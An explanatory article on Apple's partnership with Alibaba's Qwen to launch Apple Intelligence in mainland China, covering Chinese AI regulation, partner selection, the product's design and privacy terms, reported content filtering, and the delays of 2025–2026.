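# Alibaba's difficult path as Apple's AI partner in China, 2025–2026

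## Why did Apple need a Chinese AI partner, and why did it choose Alibaba?

Apple Intelligence is Apple's set of generative AI features for its phones, tablets and computers. It rewrites and summarises text, translates conversations, removes unwanted objects from photos and helps the voice assistant Siri handle more loosely worded questions. Apple first released it in the United States in October 2024. On 13 February 2025 Joe Tsai, chairman of the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing group Alibaba, said that Apple had chosen his company's AI for its phones in China, and news outlets reported that the features could launch there as early as May 2025. Developers in mainland China got the first test version on 4 November 2026, about eighteen months after that target, and Apple planned the public release for December, according to TechNode's *Apple Intelligence enters developer beta in China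 with Qwen integration* (2026).

China was too important a market for Apple to neglect. In late 2024 it accounted for 17% of Apple's revenue, but sales there had fallen 8% in a year and Huawei was already selling phones with its own AI features, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Faces Complex Approval Process in China* (2024).

The AI Tsai had in mind is Qwen, a family of models that Alibaba introduced in April 2023 under the name Tongyi Qianwen. Its core models are large language models, programs that learn to write and answer questions by training on huge amounts of text. Many Qwen models are open-weight, meaning that Alibaba publishes the trained parameters so that others can run and adapt them. Qwen3, released in April 2025, supports 119 languages and dialects, and Alibaba soon added a variant for the chips in Apple's devices. AppleInsider's *Alibaba announces upgraded Qwen3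 AI model compatible with Apple platforms* presented that variant as a sign that the Chinese launch was closer than ever, though the launch was still more than a year away.

### How Apple Intelligence works outside China

Outside China, Apple Intelligence can process a request in one of three places. An on-device model, which runs on the phone itself, handles many requests without a server. If a task is too heavy for that model, the phone sends it to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's own servers, where larger models run on Apple's chips. For some questions, Siri can also send them to an outside chatbot, at first OpenAI's ChatGPT. Apple (2024) described this arrangement when it announced the product in June 2024.

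Apple promised that its servers would keep no user data and that neither Apple nor anyone else could read what passed through them. Independent experts can inspect the code, and an iPhone won't connect to a server unless Apple has publicly logged the software on it. ChatGPT has weaker guarantees. Siri asks permission before sending a question, document or photo to OpenAI. Apple hides the user's IP address, and OpenAI agreed not to store the requests, although its usual data policies apply to people who connect a ChatGPT account. Users can also use the other features without ChatGPT.

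The models changed much more than the layout in 2026. In June, Apple (2026) presented a new generation of its own models, which it had built in collaboration with Google and its Gemini models, and which run both on devices and on Private Cloud Compute. Bloomberg had reported that iOS 27, that year's iPhone operating system, would also let users replace ChatGPT with another company's chatbot, such as Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27 Will Let You Pick Claude or Gemini Instead of ChatGPT* (2026). American companies therefore supply the models at every level of the standard product.

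### What stood in the way in China

Language was a short-lived problem. In September 2024, when the features worked only in English, Apple promised a Chinese version for the following year. TechNode reported that Apple told iPhone 16 buyers on its online stores in China that they could activate Apple Intelligence once it launched on the mainland. iOS 18.4 added support for Chinese, as BGR's *Apple Intelligence Will Launch In China With Alibaba's New AI Model* noted, but users in China still went without the features because Apple lacked official clearance.

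The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, clears generative AI services for public use. Providers must register their services with the CAC before launch, a step called filing. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regulates the phones themselves, and each phone model needs the ministry's network access permit to connect to Chinese networks. Apple had long experience of getting iPhones past the MIIT, but filing a generative AI service was new to it.

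The filing requirement was fairly new to everyone. The CAC, the MIIT and five other state bodies issued the governing rules in July 2023, and they took effect that August. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has an unofficial English translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Any company that offers generative AI to the public, Chinese companies included, has to get onto the CAC's list (Tolomia, 2026, *Apple Intelligence wins China approval, with Alibaba's AI model powering the rollout*). By August 2024, more than 190 services were on it.

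OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so the American version would have had no outside chatbot there if Apple had brought it over unchanged.

Private Cloud Compute posed a subtler problem. Article 14 of the Measures requires a provider that discovers users breaking the law with its service to act against them, store the relevant records and report to the authorities. Article 19 requires it to explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors on request, and to give them technical and data support. A server that keeps nothing and shows nothing to anyone seems hard to reconcile with these duties. However, Article 11 also forbids providers to collect personal information they do not need, and nothing in the AGORA translation rules out a design like Apple's. Apple would still have had to persuade the regulator that its design complied. The German technology site heise said in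 *Apple Intelligence in China* that if Apple had to replace its own models with a Chinese company's, Private Cloud Compute might be dropped altogether and Apple might also have to give up trade secrets.

Article 2 covers every service that generates text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. It has no exception for software that runs locally, so it includes the on-device models, even though the user's text stays on the phone. The CAC has applied it that way. When it finally registered Apple Intelligence in July 2026, it did so in a batch of seven on-device services for smartphones, including Huawei's and OPPO's, according to TechNode's *Alibaba's Qwen to be integrated into Apple Intelligence* (2026).

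Apple Intelligence also had smaller dependencies that were easy to overlook until it moved to another country. In March 2026, Apple switched the features on for some Chinese users by mistake and soon removed them. According to iphonewalle's *Apple Intelligence Accidentally Goes Live in China Before Regulatory Approval* (2026), a secondhand copy of the story, Bloomberg's Mark Gurman observed that this version still used reverse image search from Google, which China blocks.

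### Do Chinese rules ban foreign models?

Many news reports give the simpler explanation that China does not allow foreign AI models. When Tsai made his announcement, MacRumors' *Apple Partners With Alibaba to Bring iPhone AI Features to China* attributed the delay to "regulations that require it to partner with a local company". Techlicious' *China clears Apple Intelligence for launch on iPhones* made the stronger claim that generative AI services in China must run on models and infrastructure from locally licensed companies, and that Apple's usual partners do not qualify.

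The 2023 Measures contain no such rule. They cover generative AI services that the public in mainland China can use, regardless of nationality. Article 22 defines a provider as any organisation or individual, again regardless of nationality, that uses generative AI to offer a service, including through a programming interface. On that wording, Apple would itself seem to be a provider even when Alibaba's model writes the answer, so having a local partner does not relieve it of its legal duties. Article 7 requires providers to use foundation models "that have lawful sources" but does not define "lawful". An official could perhaps use that phrase to keep a foreign model out, but it falls far short of a ban.

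Article 20 comes closest to a ban on foreign services. It was absent from the draft and added in the final version (Library of Congress, 2023). If a service from outside mainland China fails to meet Chinese legal requirements, the CAC can tell other bodies to take "technical measures" against it, which in practice would mean blocking. Such a provision makes little sense if every foreign service is already illegal, because it presupposes that some could comply.

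The Measures do require providers to control content. Article 4 obliges services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and bars output that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, as well as more familiar categories such as terrorism, obscenity and false information. Article 9 holds the provider responsible for output as if it had produced the content itself. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. An American company could in principle meet these requirements, but it would have to train or filter its models to Chinese political standards and then satisfy the CAC that they comply.

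However, Article 23 refers foreign investors to other laws and administrative permits, so an obstacle could lie outside the Measures. Regulators can also apply a neutral text unevenly.

There is some evidence that foreign companies needed a Chinese partner. In November 2024 a senior CAC official told the Financial Times that they faced a "difficult and long process" unless they worked with local firms. Device makers that used Chinese companies' models already approved by the CAC could expect a "simple and straightforward approval process", according to MacRumors' summary of the interview. This evidence comes from one unnamed official speaking to one newspaper, and the official described a slower process for companies without a local partner, not a ban. According to heise's account of the same interview, the CAC was also preparing an approval procedure for foreign models, but the MacRumors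 summary doesn't mention this, so it would be unwise to rely on it much.

The eventual outcome is also evidence against a ban. Samsung, a Korean company, had its phone AI cleared in the same batch as Apple's, so foreign phone makers can file. More importantly, Apple's own writing tools are part of the Chinese release. They rewrite, proofread and summarise, while Qwen writes new text, according to *苹果智能将登陆中国* (2026), an account of Apple's announcement on the large Chinese news portal 凤凰网. Bloomberg had reported in February 2025 that the on-device models in China would remain Apple's. If that is still so, the CAC has cleared an American company's models as part of a package with Chinese partners.

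The Measures therefore do not ban foreign models, and saying that China bans them in practice is too strong. The distinction may have made little difference to Apple's planning in 2024, because the company wanted to launch within months and the regulator had indicated that going alone would take far longer. Samik Chatterjee, an analyst at JP Morgan, thought at the time that the launch could slip "well into the second half of 2025" or later unless Apple took on several Chinese partners to speed up approval. Apple took on Chinese partners but still missed that date by about a year.

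### How Apple settled on Alibaba

The first candidate was Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine and the chatbot Ernie Bot. It looked like a sensible choice because Ernie was handling about 1.5 billion requests a day from other companies' software, and the Chinese phone makers Vivo and Oppo had already built it into their devices. The Wall Street Journal reported in the spring of 2024 that Apple had approached Baidu, and by the end of the year engineers from the two companies were adapting Ernie for the iPhone.

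Apple's work with Baidu ran into two problems, according to an account by the technology news site The Information that Gao and Chen relayed in *Apple Intelligence reportedly aims for China debut amid Baidu integration hurdles*. Baidu's Ernie model gave inconsistent answers, even to basic questions. The companies also disagreed over data, because Baidu wanted to keep and analyse what users asked, while Apple was promising customers that nobody would. Better engineering might have fixed the answers, but Apple seems unlikely to have given way on privacy, which was the reason a customer might prefer its AI to anyone else's. In February 2025 The Information also reported that Baidu's models had failed to meet Apple's requirements. Both reports come from the same outlet, so the later one does not independently confirm the earlier.

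Apple was meanwhile talking to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the start-up Moonshot, according to the Financial Times. The press also speculated about Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat, and Zhipu AI, a start-up that supplied Samsung's phones in China. MacRumors reported in the week of Tsai's announcement that Apple had passed over DeepSeek, which had just startled the industry with a model that cost far less to develop than its rivals'.

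It is less clear why these companies lost out. Caixin Global's *Apple, Alibaba Join Forces to Bring AI to iPhones in China* (2025) comes with an AI-written digest, labelled "for reference only", that gives plausible reasons for most of them. According to the digest, Tencent and ByteDance were in dispute with Apple over its 30% App Store commission. Zhipu, with a little over a thousand employees, lacked the scale and experience for a customer like Apple. Baidu kept its model developers and business team apart, which made cooperation cumbersome. The commission dispute doesn't fully explain why Tencent and ByteDance lost out, because the digest also mentions disagreements over commissions in its entry on Alibaba. Caixin's own reporters, citing three sources, wrote only that Apple was working more closely with Alibaba and that it remained unclear whether the arrangement was exclusive.

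Tsai said later that day at the World Government Summit in Dubai that Apple had talked to a number of Chinese companies and "in the end they chose to do business with us". He said Apple wanted to use Alibaba's AI "to power their phones". In the remarks MacRumors quoted, he gave no reason for the choice and no launch date. According to The Information, the two companies had by then submitted material to the Chinese authorities.

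Apple's reasons for choosing Alibaba have to be inferred. Alibaba had a strong model family and was large enough to serve a customer of Apple's size, and talks with Baidu, the obvious alternative, had run into trouble. Data may have been the deciding factor. *Alibaba's Qwen AI model to integrate into Apple Intelligence in landmark partnership* (闫, 2026), a story from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that when the partnership became official in autumn 2026, Alibaba promised not to train its models on users' requests or the answers. That is close to the concession Baidu had reportedly refused, but a company can keep such a promise and still store the data. Whether Alibaba offered the same terms in early 2025 is unknown.

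### Apple's silence and Baidu's second role

For a long time, only Alibaba spoke openly about the deal. In November 2025 neither partner had given a possible release date, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Expansion to China Progresses With New Feedback Form* (2025). Apple said in a footnote to its June 2026 press release that Siri AI, the rebuilt version of its assistant, and the other new features would not be available in China while it worked through "regulatory requirements". It did not name a partner. Apple confirmed the use of Qwen on 31 October 2026, four days before the test version came out, according to TechNode's *Apple confirms Qwen integration for China AI rollout* (2026). This was more than twenty months after Alibaba had spoken about the deal in Dubai.

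Baidu also remained involved. According to a February 2025 Bloomberg report, retold by BGR, Alibaba would filter the output of Apple's models to meet government requirements, while Baidu would handle search features and Visual Intelligence, which identifies what the phone's camera sees. On 15 July 2026, the day the CAC announced its clearance, representatives of Alibaba and Baidu each told the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, that their company was working with Apple. Daring Fireball's *Apple Intelligence OK'd to Launch in China* (2026) quotes the passage.

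Baidu had a smaller role in the test version than Bloomberg had described. Visual Intelligence has three buttons, for asking, translating and searching, according to DoNews' *一文看清楚*, a Chinese guide to the new features. Qwen answers the questions. Baidu's image recognition is the default for searching and looks for pictures similar to what the camera shows, and shopping apps such as Dewu can add results. The version Apple released by mistake in March still used Google's image search for this.

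## How does Apple Intelligence work in China, and what does it leave out?

Apple's own models run the basic features in the Chinese version of Apple Intelligence, mostly on the phone. Alibaba's Qwen handles requests that need broader knowledge or longer writing, but only for users who turn it on. The two companies have described this arrangement publicly but have said far less about how the product complies with Chinese content rules, the main subject of Bloomberg's February 2025 report.

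### The design Bloomberg reported

Bloomberg reported that Alibaba's filter would be a layer of software on top of Apple's on-device models that would, in BGR's words, "censor and filter AI output". Under this arrangement, if government officials wanted a model itself changed, they could have Alibaba tell Apple, which would then modify it. iDownloadBlog's *Apple testing iOS 18.6 with possible Apple Intelligence features tailored for China* repeated this part of Bloomberg's report.

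Neither company has explained how the filter makes its decisions, but software of this kind generally doesn't change the model. The model writes a sentence, the filter checks it against its rules, and the user sees the sentence, an altered version or a refusal. When a new topic becomes sensitive, the filter's owner only has to update the rules. Changing the model is slower, because Apple would have to train it further and send a new copy to every phone, but retraining could stop problematic answers that a filter would miss. Apple would have had reason to act on complaints about the output, since a provider is liable for what its service produces.

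### A model trained for China

In August 2026 Reuters reported that Apple had trained its own AI model for the Chinese market with Alibaba's support. Bloomberg had said eighteen months earlier that the models on the phone would be Apple's, so the new information was that Apple had made a separate one for China. PhoneArena's *Apple has trained its own AI model for the Chinese market* called the model a break from Apple's strategy of relying on local models in China, which overstates the change.

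PhoneArena had no details of Alibaba's support. Alibaba could have supplied Chinese training text, lent computing capacity or tested the finished model against the content rules. Knowing which it did would help explain how the product controls content. If Apple trained its model on text that Alibaba had already screened, the model would have learned less of what the authorities object to, and a filter would have less to block.

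Press coverage of Apple's October announcement supports part of the Reuters story. The Chinese technology site ifanr (爱范儿) wrote in *刚刚，国行 Apple 智能官宣，但满血 SiriAI 还得等* (2026) that Apple had developed the on-device models itself and customised them for users in mainland China. It is therefore fairly safe to say that Chinese iPhones run a Chinese version of Apple's models, though "customised" could mean anything from light adjustment to training a new model. The article did not mention any help from Alibaba, so the claim that Alibaba helped make the Chinese version still rests on the Reuters report.

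### Is Alibaba's filter in the product?

The best evidence comes from code in the fifth test version of iOS 27. According to a short TechNode item, the code refers to a version of Apple Intelligence for mainland China that requires a "security mechanism" provided by a local company. The phone would download the mechanism and update it automatically. The phone would process requests itself, without sending them to Apple or the local company. Apple would also collect some information anonymously and share it in aggregate, but TechNode doesn't say with whom.

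This fits Bloomberg's description well. A filter for on-device models has to run on the phone to keep the user's text there, and automatic updates would let the filter's owner change the rules without waiting for a new version of iOS. However, the code does not name Alibaba, and "security mechanism" could cover more than political content. Because the code comes from a test version, it shows only that Apple was preparing something. The press accounts of the October announcement do not mention a filter.

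The filter is therefore likely but unconfirmed. The government's reported power to have Apple's models changed is supported by even less evidence, because Bloomberg's report remains the only source.

### What Apple announced in October 2026

Apple published a statement, "Apple Intelligence features are coming to users in China", in its Chinese newsroom on 31 October 2026 (30 October in the United States). *Apple confirms its AI features reach China in December, with Qwen* (Constantin, 2026) reports, citing the statement, that the features run on Apple's own models. Users can also use Qwen in Siri, Writing Tools and Visual Intelligence.

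爱范儿 compared Qwen's role to ChatGPT's abroad. Apple's on-device models form the base, and Qwen adds cloud computing power for harder tasks. The site also reported, citing unnamed sources, that the partnership uses several models rather than a single version of Qwen, and that Alibaba will keep replacing them with newer ones.

Private Cloud Compute, the Apple servers that handle heavier tasks outside China, is missing from this description. Apple may have left it out in China, a possibility heise had raised. The CAC registered Apple Intelligence as an on-device service, which is consistent with a version without Apple's servers but doesn't prove it. If Apple did leave them out, any request too heavy for the phone is either sent to Alibaba or not answered.

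### One request, step by step

Apple says Siri users can ask Qwen about photos, PDFs and presentations, according to 凤凰网. For example, a tenant in Shanghai could ask how much notice the landlord must give under a rental contract saved as a PDF. The two announcements describe part of what happens next, and ifanr's (爱范儿) hands-on review of the first test version, *实测 iPhone 国行 AI* (2026), describes another part. The reviewers asked for a travel plan, not about a document, so a PDF may involve an extra screen or two.

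Siri first determines whether it can answer a request on its own. In the review, it handled simple everyday questions and basic settings itself. A question about a contract would probably go to Qwen. Neither company has described how Siri decides or where the software for this runs, though it is presumably on the phone. It is also unclear how Siri would get the contract, because seeing what is on the screen is a feature of Siri AI, which the Chinese release lacks.

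The phone then asks for permission to use Qwen. In the review, it also prompted the user to log in to a Qwen account. When the reviewers refused, Siri did not answer the question, so a user who wants Siri to answer such a question has to share the request with Alibaba.

Users must log in. They can use a Qwen account, which lets them see past requests in Alibaba's Qwen app, or sign in with an Apple account and hide their email address from Alibaba, 爱范儿 reported. Even with the address hidden, either kind of account would let Alibaba link a user's requests. Outside China, a ChatGPT account is optional.

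Once the user agrees, the request leaves the phone. Users can choose what information they share, according to 闫, who reported Alibaba's announcement for Xinhua. Neither company has said whether Qwen receives the whole PDF or only the relevant passages. There is also no report that Apple hides the user's IP address from Alibaba, as it does from OpenAI.

Alibaba's promise not to train its models on requests or answers applies from this point. Apple had included a similar term in a support guide for Mac users, which it posted on its Chinese website in August and removed within a day. Reuters spotted the guide, and MacRumors' *Apple Briefly Posts China Guide for Connecting Siri to Qwen AI* (2026) reported that it barred Alibaba from using submitted material for training.

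There is no report that Alibaba has also agreed not to store requests, as OpenAI did. The request history in the Qwen app suggests that Alibaba keeps them, at least for people who log in with a Qwen account. It is not publicly known how long Alibaba keeps them or whether it treats people who sign in through Apple differently. Storage may matter more to the tenant than training, since a rental contract contains names, addresses and a signature.

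Finally, Qwen's answer comes back to Siri. The travel plan took seven or eight seconds. Alibaba already has to keep Qwen's answers within Chinese content rules because Qwen is itself a public AI service. Neither company has said whether the "security mechanism" on the phone checks them again.

The phone itself handles most requests, such as removing a passer-by from a photo or translating a phone call. Apple says it does not store and cannot access the personal data these features use.

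### Is Qwen the "backbone"?

In 闫's report for Xinhua, Wang Xiaojie, an AI expert at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, described Qwen's role more boldly. He said this was the first time a top global maker of consumer hardware had used a Chinese model as its "primary system-level AI backbone" in China.

By Apple's account, Qwen is an optional extension of Apple Intelligence in China. Users who never turn it on still have photo editing, translation, summaries, custom emoji and text-rewriting tools. Siri also determines when to offer Qwen, so Alibaba's model depends on Apple's software to receive any requests.

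Wang's description is still partly right. Qwen is built into the operating system at three points, and it is the only general chatbot that Apple has announced for the Chinese version, so every long or open-ended answer will come from it. If Alibaba also helped to train Apple's Chinese model, its influence extends beyond the listed features. But based on what Apple has said, "primary" is wrong. The claim to be first also depends on the word "primary", because Samsung's phones in China already used Zhipu AI's models.

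### Features in the first release

The list below combines Apple's announcement, as 凤凰网 and 爱范儿 reported it, with what reviewers found in the first test version.

| Feature | What it does | Whose technology |
|---|---|---|
| Siri | Takes typed as well as spoken requests, copes better with muddled phrasing and follows a conversation | Apple; Qwen for harder questions |
| Writing Tools | Rewrites, proofreads and summarises text, or turns it into lists and tables | Apple; Qwen for new text and images |
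| Visual Intelligence | Identifies objects and places through the camera and translates text | Qwen for questions; Baidu by default for image search |
| Clean Up | Removes people and objects from photos | Apple, on the phone |
| Photo search and memory films | Finds photos and video clips from a description, or makes a film from one | Apple |
| Live Translation | Translates messages, calls and face-to-face conversations | Apple, on the phone |
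| Genmoji | Makes custom emoji from a description | Apple |
| Mail and notifications | Summarises them and puts urgent ones first; suggests replies to emails | Apple |
| Notes and calls | Summarises transcripts of recordings | Apple |

Live Translation works in ordinary text messages to Android phones as well as in iMessage. For face-to-face conversations, the user needs AirPods 4 with noise cancellation, or AirPods Pro 2 or later.

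It was also among the features that impressed 爱范儿 most. Translations of everyday speech arrived in under a second, although each language needs a download of about two gigabytes. Clean Up worked well on distant figures against a plain background but left blurred patches on grass and cobblestones. Writing Tools opened in any text field, including those in WeChat and other Chinese apps, but handled tone less well. A curt message asking about a late proposal still sounded stiff after the "friendly" setting rewrote it.

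Qwen did worse than its reputation suggests. When asked to plan a four-day trip to the Jiuzhaigou valley, a national park in Sichuan, it produced a bare outline. The reviewers found this much weaker than the answer to the same question in Alibaba's own app, but did not explain the difference. Apple may ask for short answers that suit Siri, or Alibaba may use a smaller model for these requests.

All of this comes from the first test version, within hours of its release, so some of it will have improved since. The download took up twelve gigabytes, and photo search and notification summaries could need a day or two to index the phone's contents before working properly. In another early account, relayed by DoNews, the Photos app sometimes crashed and an iPhone 16 Pro became noticeably warm.

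### Which phones and which users get it

As abroad, the features require an iPhone 15 Pro or 15 Pro Max, any iPhone 16 or later model, an iPhone Air, or an iPhone Duo (Apple's folding phone). Constantin added that both Siri and the phone must be set to English or simplified Chinese.

Whether a phone gets the Chinese version depends on where its owner bought it, where the owner is and which account is on it. According to 爱范儿, any one of these conditions is enough:

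- The owner bought the phone in mainland China.
- The user is in mainland China with an Apple account whose billing address is there.
- The user is in mainland China and has not signed in to an Apple account.

Alibaba's announcement includes the purchase rule and the account rule but omits the one about phones without an account. A phone from the mainland keeps the Chinese version abroad, so taking it to Singapore does not enable ChatGPT. A visitor to the mainland with a foreign iPhone and a foreign account meets none of the conditions and should keep the international version.

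These rules cover more people than Bloomberg had expected. According to BGR, Bloomberg reported in February 2025 that the Chinese requirements would apply only to devices bought in China. Under the final rules, someone who lives in Shanghai and uses a mainland account gets the Chinese version even on an iPhone bought in Tokyo.

### What is missing

The largest gap is Siri AI, which can see what is on the screen, draw on the user's messages, emails and photos, and carry out a task across several apps. The Siri in the Chinese release has a new look and access to Qwen, but is otherwise close to the old assistant. 爱范儿 found that it could not handle two instructions in one sentence, and described the whole package as essentially the version that users abroad received in 2024. Apple has also left out the other new features it presented in June 2026. 凤凰网's *iOS 27.3测试版上线* (2026), citing MacRumors,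 reports that the separate Siri app is missing too.

Apple's only public explanation for the absence of Siri AI in China is the "regulatory requirements" it cited in June. Google's part in Apple's newest models may make approval harder, but Apple has not said so. Language doesn't explain the absence, because Siri AI gained five languages in the last week of October and the test version of iOS 27.3 for other countries already supports it in traditional Chinese, the script used in Hong Kong and Taiwan.

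Bloomberg reported some smaller omissions in October. Image Playground, Apple's app for making pictures, and the newer version of Genmoji would be missing, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026). Qwen can still make pictures in Writing Tools, so China has not ruled out image generation altogether. In 2025, iDownloadBlog expected Alibaba's models to take over everything that OpenAI's did abroad, including making pictures in Image Playground. Alibaba got all of that work except Image Playground, which the first release lacks.

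Bloomberg also said that the tools for generating text would be limited. It may have meant that, in Writing Tools, Apple handles rewriting while Qwen generates new text. But Apple and ChatGPT split these tasks in much the same way abroad, so there could be a further restriction that is not publicly known.

The release is for iPhones only. In the July statement that Daring Fireball quoted, Alibaba said Qwen would also be part of Apple Intelligence on iPads, Macs and the Vision Pro headset. The support guide that Apple posted and withdrew in August was for Macs running macOS 26.6 or later, so work on the Mac version was evidently well advanced. Apple now says other devices will follow once it has the necessary approvals, but has given no date.

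### Release status

iOS 27.3 moved through testing on schedule. Developers in China could turn on Apple Intelligence once they had installed November's first test version, as MacRumors' *iOS 27.3 Beta Brings Apple Intelligence to China* (2026) reported. A third version followed on 1 December, two weeks after the second, and the public release was still due that month, according to 快科技's *苹果iOS 27.3 Beta 3发布！正式版本月登场 果粉心心念念的国行AI马上来* (2026).

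Apple issued the release candidate, the version that goes out to the public unless a serious fault turns up, on 7 December in the United States (early on 8 December in China). Levytam (2026), in *Apple Releases iOS 27.3 and iPadOS 27.3 Release Candidates*, gave its build number as 24C65. Based on Apple's usual timing, 快科技 (2026), in *苹果iOS 27.3 RC准正式版发布！国行AI即将登场 iPhone Duo新增2D人脸解锁*, expected the public version in the week of 14 December. The list for that release still included the Chinese features but not Siri AI.

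## Why did the May 2025 launch not happen?

Apple did not have the CAC's approval in May 2025, and without it Apple could not legally offer Apple Intelligence in China. Apple had not promised a launch that month either. Bloomberg had reported the date, citing unnamed people. Apple gave no launch date for China until 31 October 2026, when it announced a December launch.

### Where the date came from

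Bloomberg reported on 14 February 2025, the day after Joe Tsai spoke in Dubai, that Apple was preparing a Chinese version for the middle of the year. *Apple will reportedly collaborate with Alibaba to release ‘censored’ AI in China* (Sankaran, 2025) gave Bloomberg's timing as "as early as May". May was the earliest date in a range, and a July release would still have fitted the report.

Three days before the Bloomberg story, The Information reported that Apple and Alibaba had already submitted jointly developed features for approval, according to Li (2025) on the Chinese business news site TMTPost. A CAC official had also suggested in November 2024 that approval would be simple with Chinese models, so three months may have looked long enough. But Apple reportedly planned to keep its own models on the phone, and the CAC had not approved those, so the official's remark may never have applied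 to this product.

That spring, Bloomberg's Mark Gurman still expected a mid-year launch. According to heise online's *Apple Intelligence for China*, he wrote in his newsletter that the features would probably come with iOS 18.5 and that iOS 18.4 already contained early traces of them. If the features were delayed, Apple had iOS 18.6 ready for the summer.

iOS 18.5 came out in May without the Chinese features. By early June the expected launch had moved to iOS 18.6, according to iDrop News' *US-China Trade War is Holding Back Apple Intelligence in China*. Apple would release that update some time after its developer conference, which opened on 9 June. Five days before the conference, the Financial Times explained what was holding up the launch.

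### The Financial Times report of June 2025

On 4 June, Zijing Wu, Cheng Leng and Michael Acton reported in the Financial Times that Apple and Alibaba had submitted several AI products to the CAC that year, but the applications had stalled there. Two people familiar with the matter blamed growing uncertainty in US-China relations. Christoffel quoted the opening of their article in *China is forcing Apple Intelligence delays as trade war leverage*.

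If The Information was also right, the CAC had received at least some of the applications by 11 February. They would then have been pending for almost three months at the start of May and nearly four when the Financial Times published its story. It is not publicly known which products the companies had submitted.

Both people blamed international tensions, but only one described the role of the State Council, China's cabinet. That person said Beijing was taking longer to review any deal involving an American company, especially in sensitive fields such as AI. Final clearance had to come from the State Council, which was also involved in the trade talks with Washington, and the applications could move quickly if it agreed. Apple, Alibaba, the CAC and the State Council did not respond to the newspaper's requests for comment, according to iClarified's *Apple AI Launch in China Delayed Amid Approval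 Roadblocks and Trade Tensions* (2025).

The US Commerce Department's export control office had raised concerns with Apple and Alibaba but had no direct power to block their alliance, according to a person cited by Humayun in *Apple partnership with Alibaba stalled due to regulatory bottleneck*. The White House and members of Congress were also examining the deal, Yang (2025) reported in May in *Alibaba shares slide as AI deal with Apple faces U.S. scrutiny*.

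#### How far the tariffs explain the wait

In April 2025 the United States added a 34% tariff on Chinese goods, bringing the total to 54%. Several rounds of retaliation then raised the American rate to 145% and the Chinese rate on American goods to 125%. China also began requiring export licences for some rare earth minerals and magnets. In mid-May the two governments agreed to negotiate and cut back most of the increases, according to AppleInsider's *Trump trade war delays Apple Intelligence's debut in China* (2025).

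The 145% tariff was therefore no longer in force when the Financial Times report came out, although many accounts of the report mention it. Relations between China and the United States were still poor. China had recently accused the United States of "severely violating" their Geneva agreement, objecting to American limits on sales of chip design software and to cancelled student visas, according to Cult of Mac's *Trade tensions stall Apple Intelligence rollout in China*. Apple was also under pressure from Washington. In late May President Trump said the company would pay a 25% tariff on iPhones sold in the United States but made elsewhere, according to a Reuters story in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

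The timing of the tariffs fits the missed launch reasonably well. About seven weeks passed between The Information's report and the April increase, and a review can take that long without any political cause. The worst of the trade war then came in the weeks when the CAC would have had to approve the product for a May launch. But the timing alone doesn't show that the tariffs caused the delay, and neither government has said that they affected the applications.

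Some outlets went further than the Financial Times's two sources, who spoke only of uncertainty in the passage Christoffel quoted. Christoffel's headline called the delay "trade war leverage", and AppleInsider found it hard not to see it as retaliation. iDrop News was more careful, writing that it was unclear whether China was using the applications as a bargaining chip or simply examining American companies more closely. People outside the government would have difficulty telling which it was.

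#### The comparison with 300 approved models

According to the Financial Times, the CAC had by then approved more than 300 domestic AI models. The regulator therefore seems to have treated Apple and Alibaba differently by making them wait, particularly since Alibaba was a Chinese company with approved models of its own.

The 300 approvals do not show how quickly the CAC would normally clear a product like Apple's. The CAC had never cleared AI models designed specifically for smartphones until it cleared Apple Intelligence in July 2026, according to Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026). Apple's Chinese rivals got their clearance in the same batch, but they had been selling phones with AI features throughout this period, while Apple could offer none.

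### The dates that followed

iOS 18.6 did not bring the features to China that summer. The next obvious occasion was the iPhone 17, which went on sale in September 2025, but Chinese buyers got that phone without Apple Intelligence too. In October Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, told a financial forum in Shanghai that the company was working to bring the features to China. He gave no timeline, according to The Next Web's *Apple Intelligence briefly goes live in China without approval*.

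A more concrete sign appeared in November, when Apple's website carried a feedback form for Apple Intelligence. The form accepted only phone numbers with China's +86 code, so Apple evidently meant it for users in China rather than Chinese speakers elsewhere. MacRumors reported that it covered Writing Tools, Clean Up, suggested replies, and summaries of emails and notifications. MacRumors did not list Visual Intelligence, for which Apple was reportedly relying on Baidu.

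MacRumors thought iOS 26.2, due in December, might include the Chinese version if Apple got approval in time. A trade truce between the United States and China had removed one apparent obstacle. However, the test versions of iOS 26.2 contained no sign of Chinese support, and Apple soon took the form down. The form showed that Apple was preparing to serve Chinese users, but Apple could do that without knowing when the CAC would decide. The CAC gave its clearance about eight months later, so the truce alone had not been enough to get the applications approved quickly.

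| Date | Expected launch | Basis | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2025 | Mid-2025, as early as May | Bloomberg, citing unnamed people | No launch in May |
| Spring 2025 | iOS 18.5, or iOS 18.6 in the summer | Gurman's newsletter | Neither update brought the features to China |
| September 2025 | The iPhone 17 launch | An obvious occasion, not an announced date | The phone went on sale in China without them |
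| November 2025 | Possibly iOS 26.2 in December | MacRumors' speculation | Apple removed the feedback form, and the update did not bring the features |
| 31 March 2026 | No launch soon | Gurman, after the accidental activation | The first developer beta came on 4 November |

### The accidental activation of March 2026

In the early hours of 31 March 2026 in China (30 March in the United States), some iPhone users found a new "Apple Intelligence and Siri" entry in their settings. Tech bloggers said it appeared on the iPhone 15 Pro and later models running iOS 26.4. Users could turn the features on and download the AI models. According to posts described in City News Service's *Apple Says Chinese Mainland iPhone AI Rollout Not Official* (2026), users had live translation, Clean Up, Writing Tools, custom emoji and Image Playground. On the iPhone 16 and later, they could also open Visual Intelligence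 with the camera button.

The release looked at first like the real launch. Christoffel, in *Apple Intelligence rolling out now in China, per user reports*, initially reasoned that it was probably too widespread to be a mistake, then added an update saying that Apple had pulled it. It was also unclear where the features had come from. L0vetodream, a well-known Apple leaker, said they had arrived with the first test version of iOS 26.5, according to AppleInsider's *Apple Intelligence finally rolls out in China* (2026).

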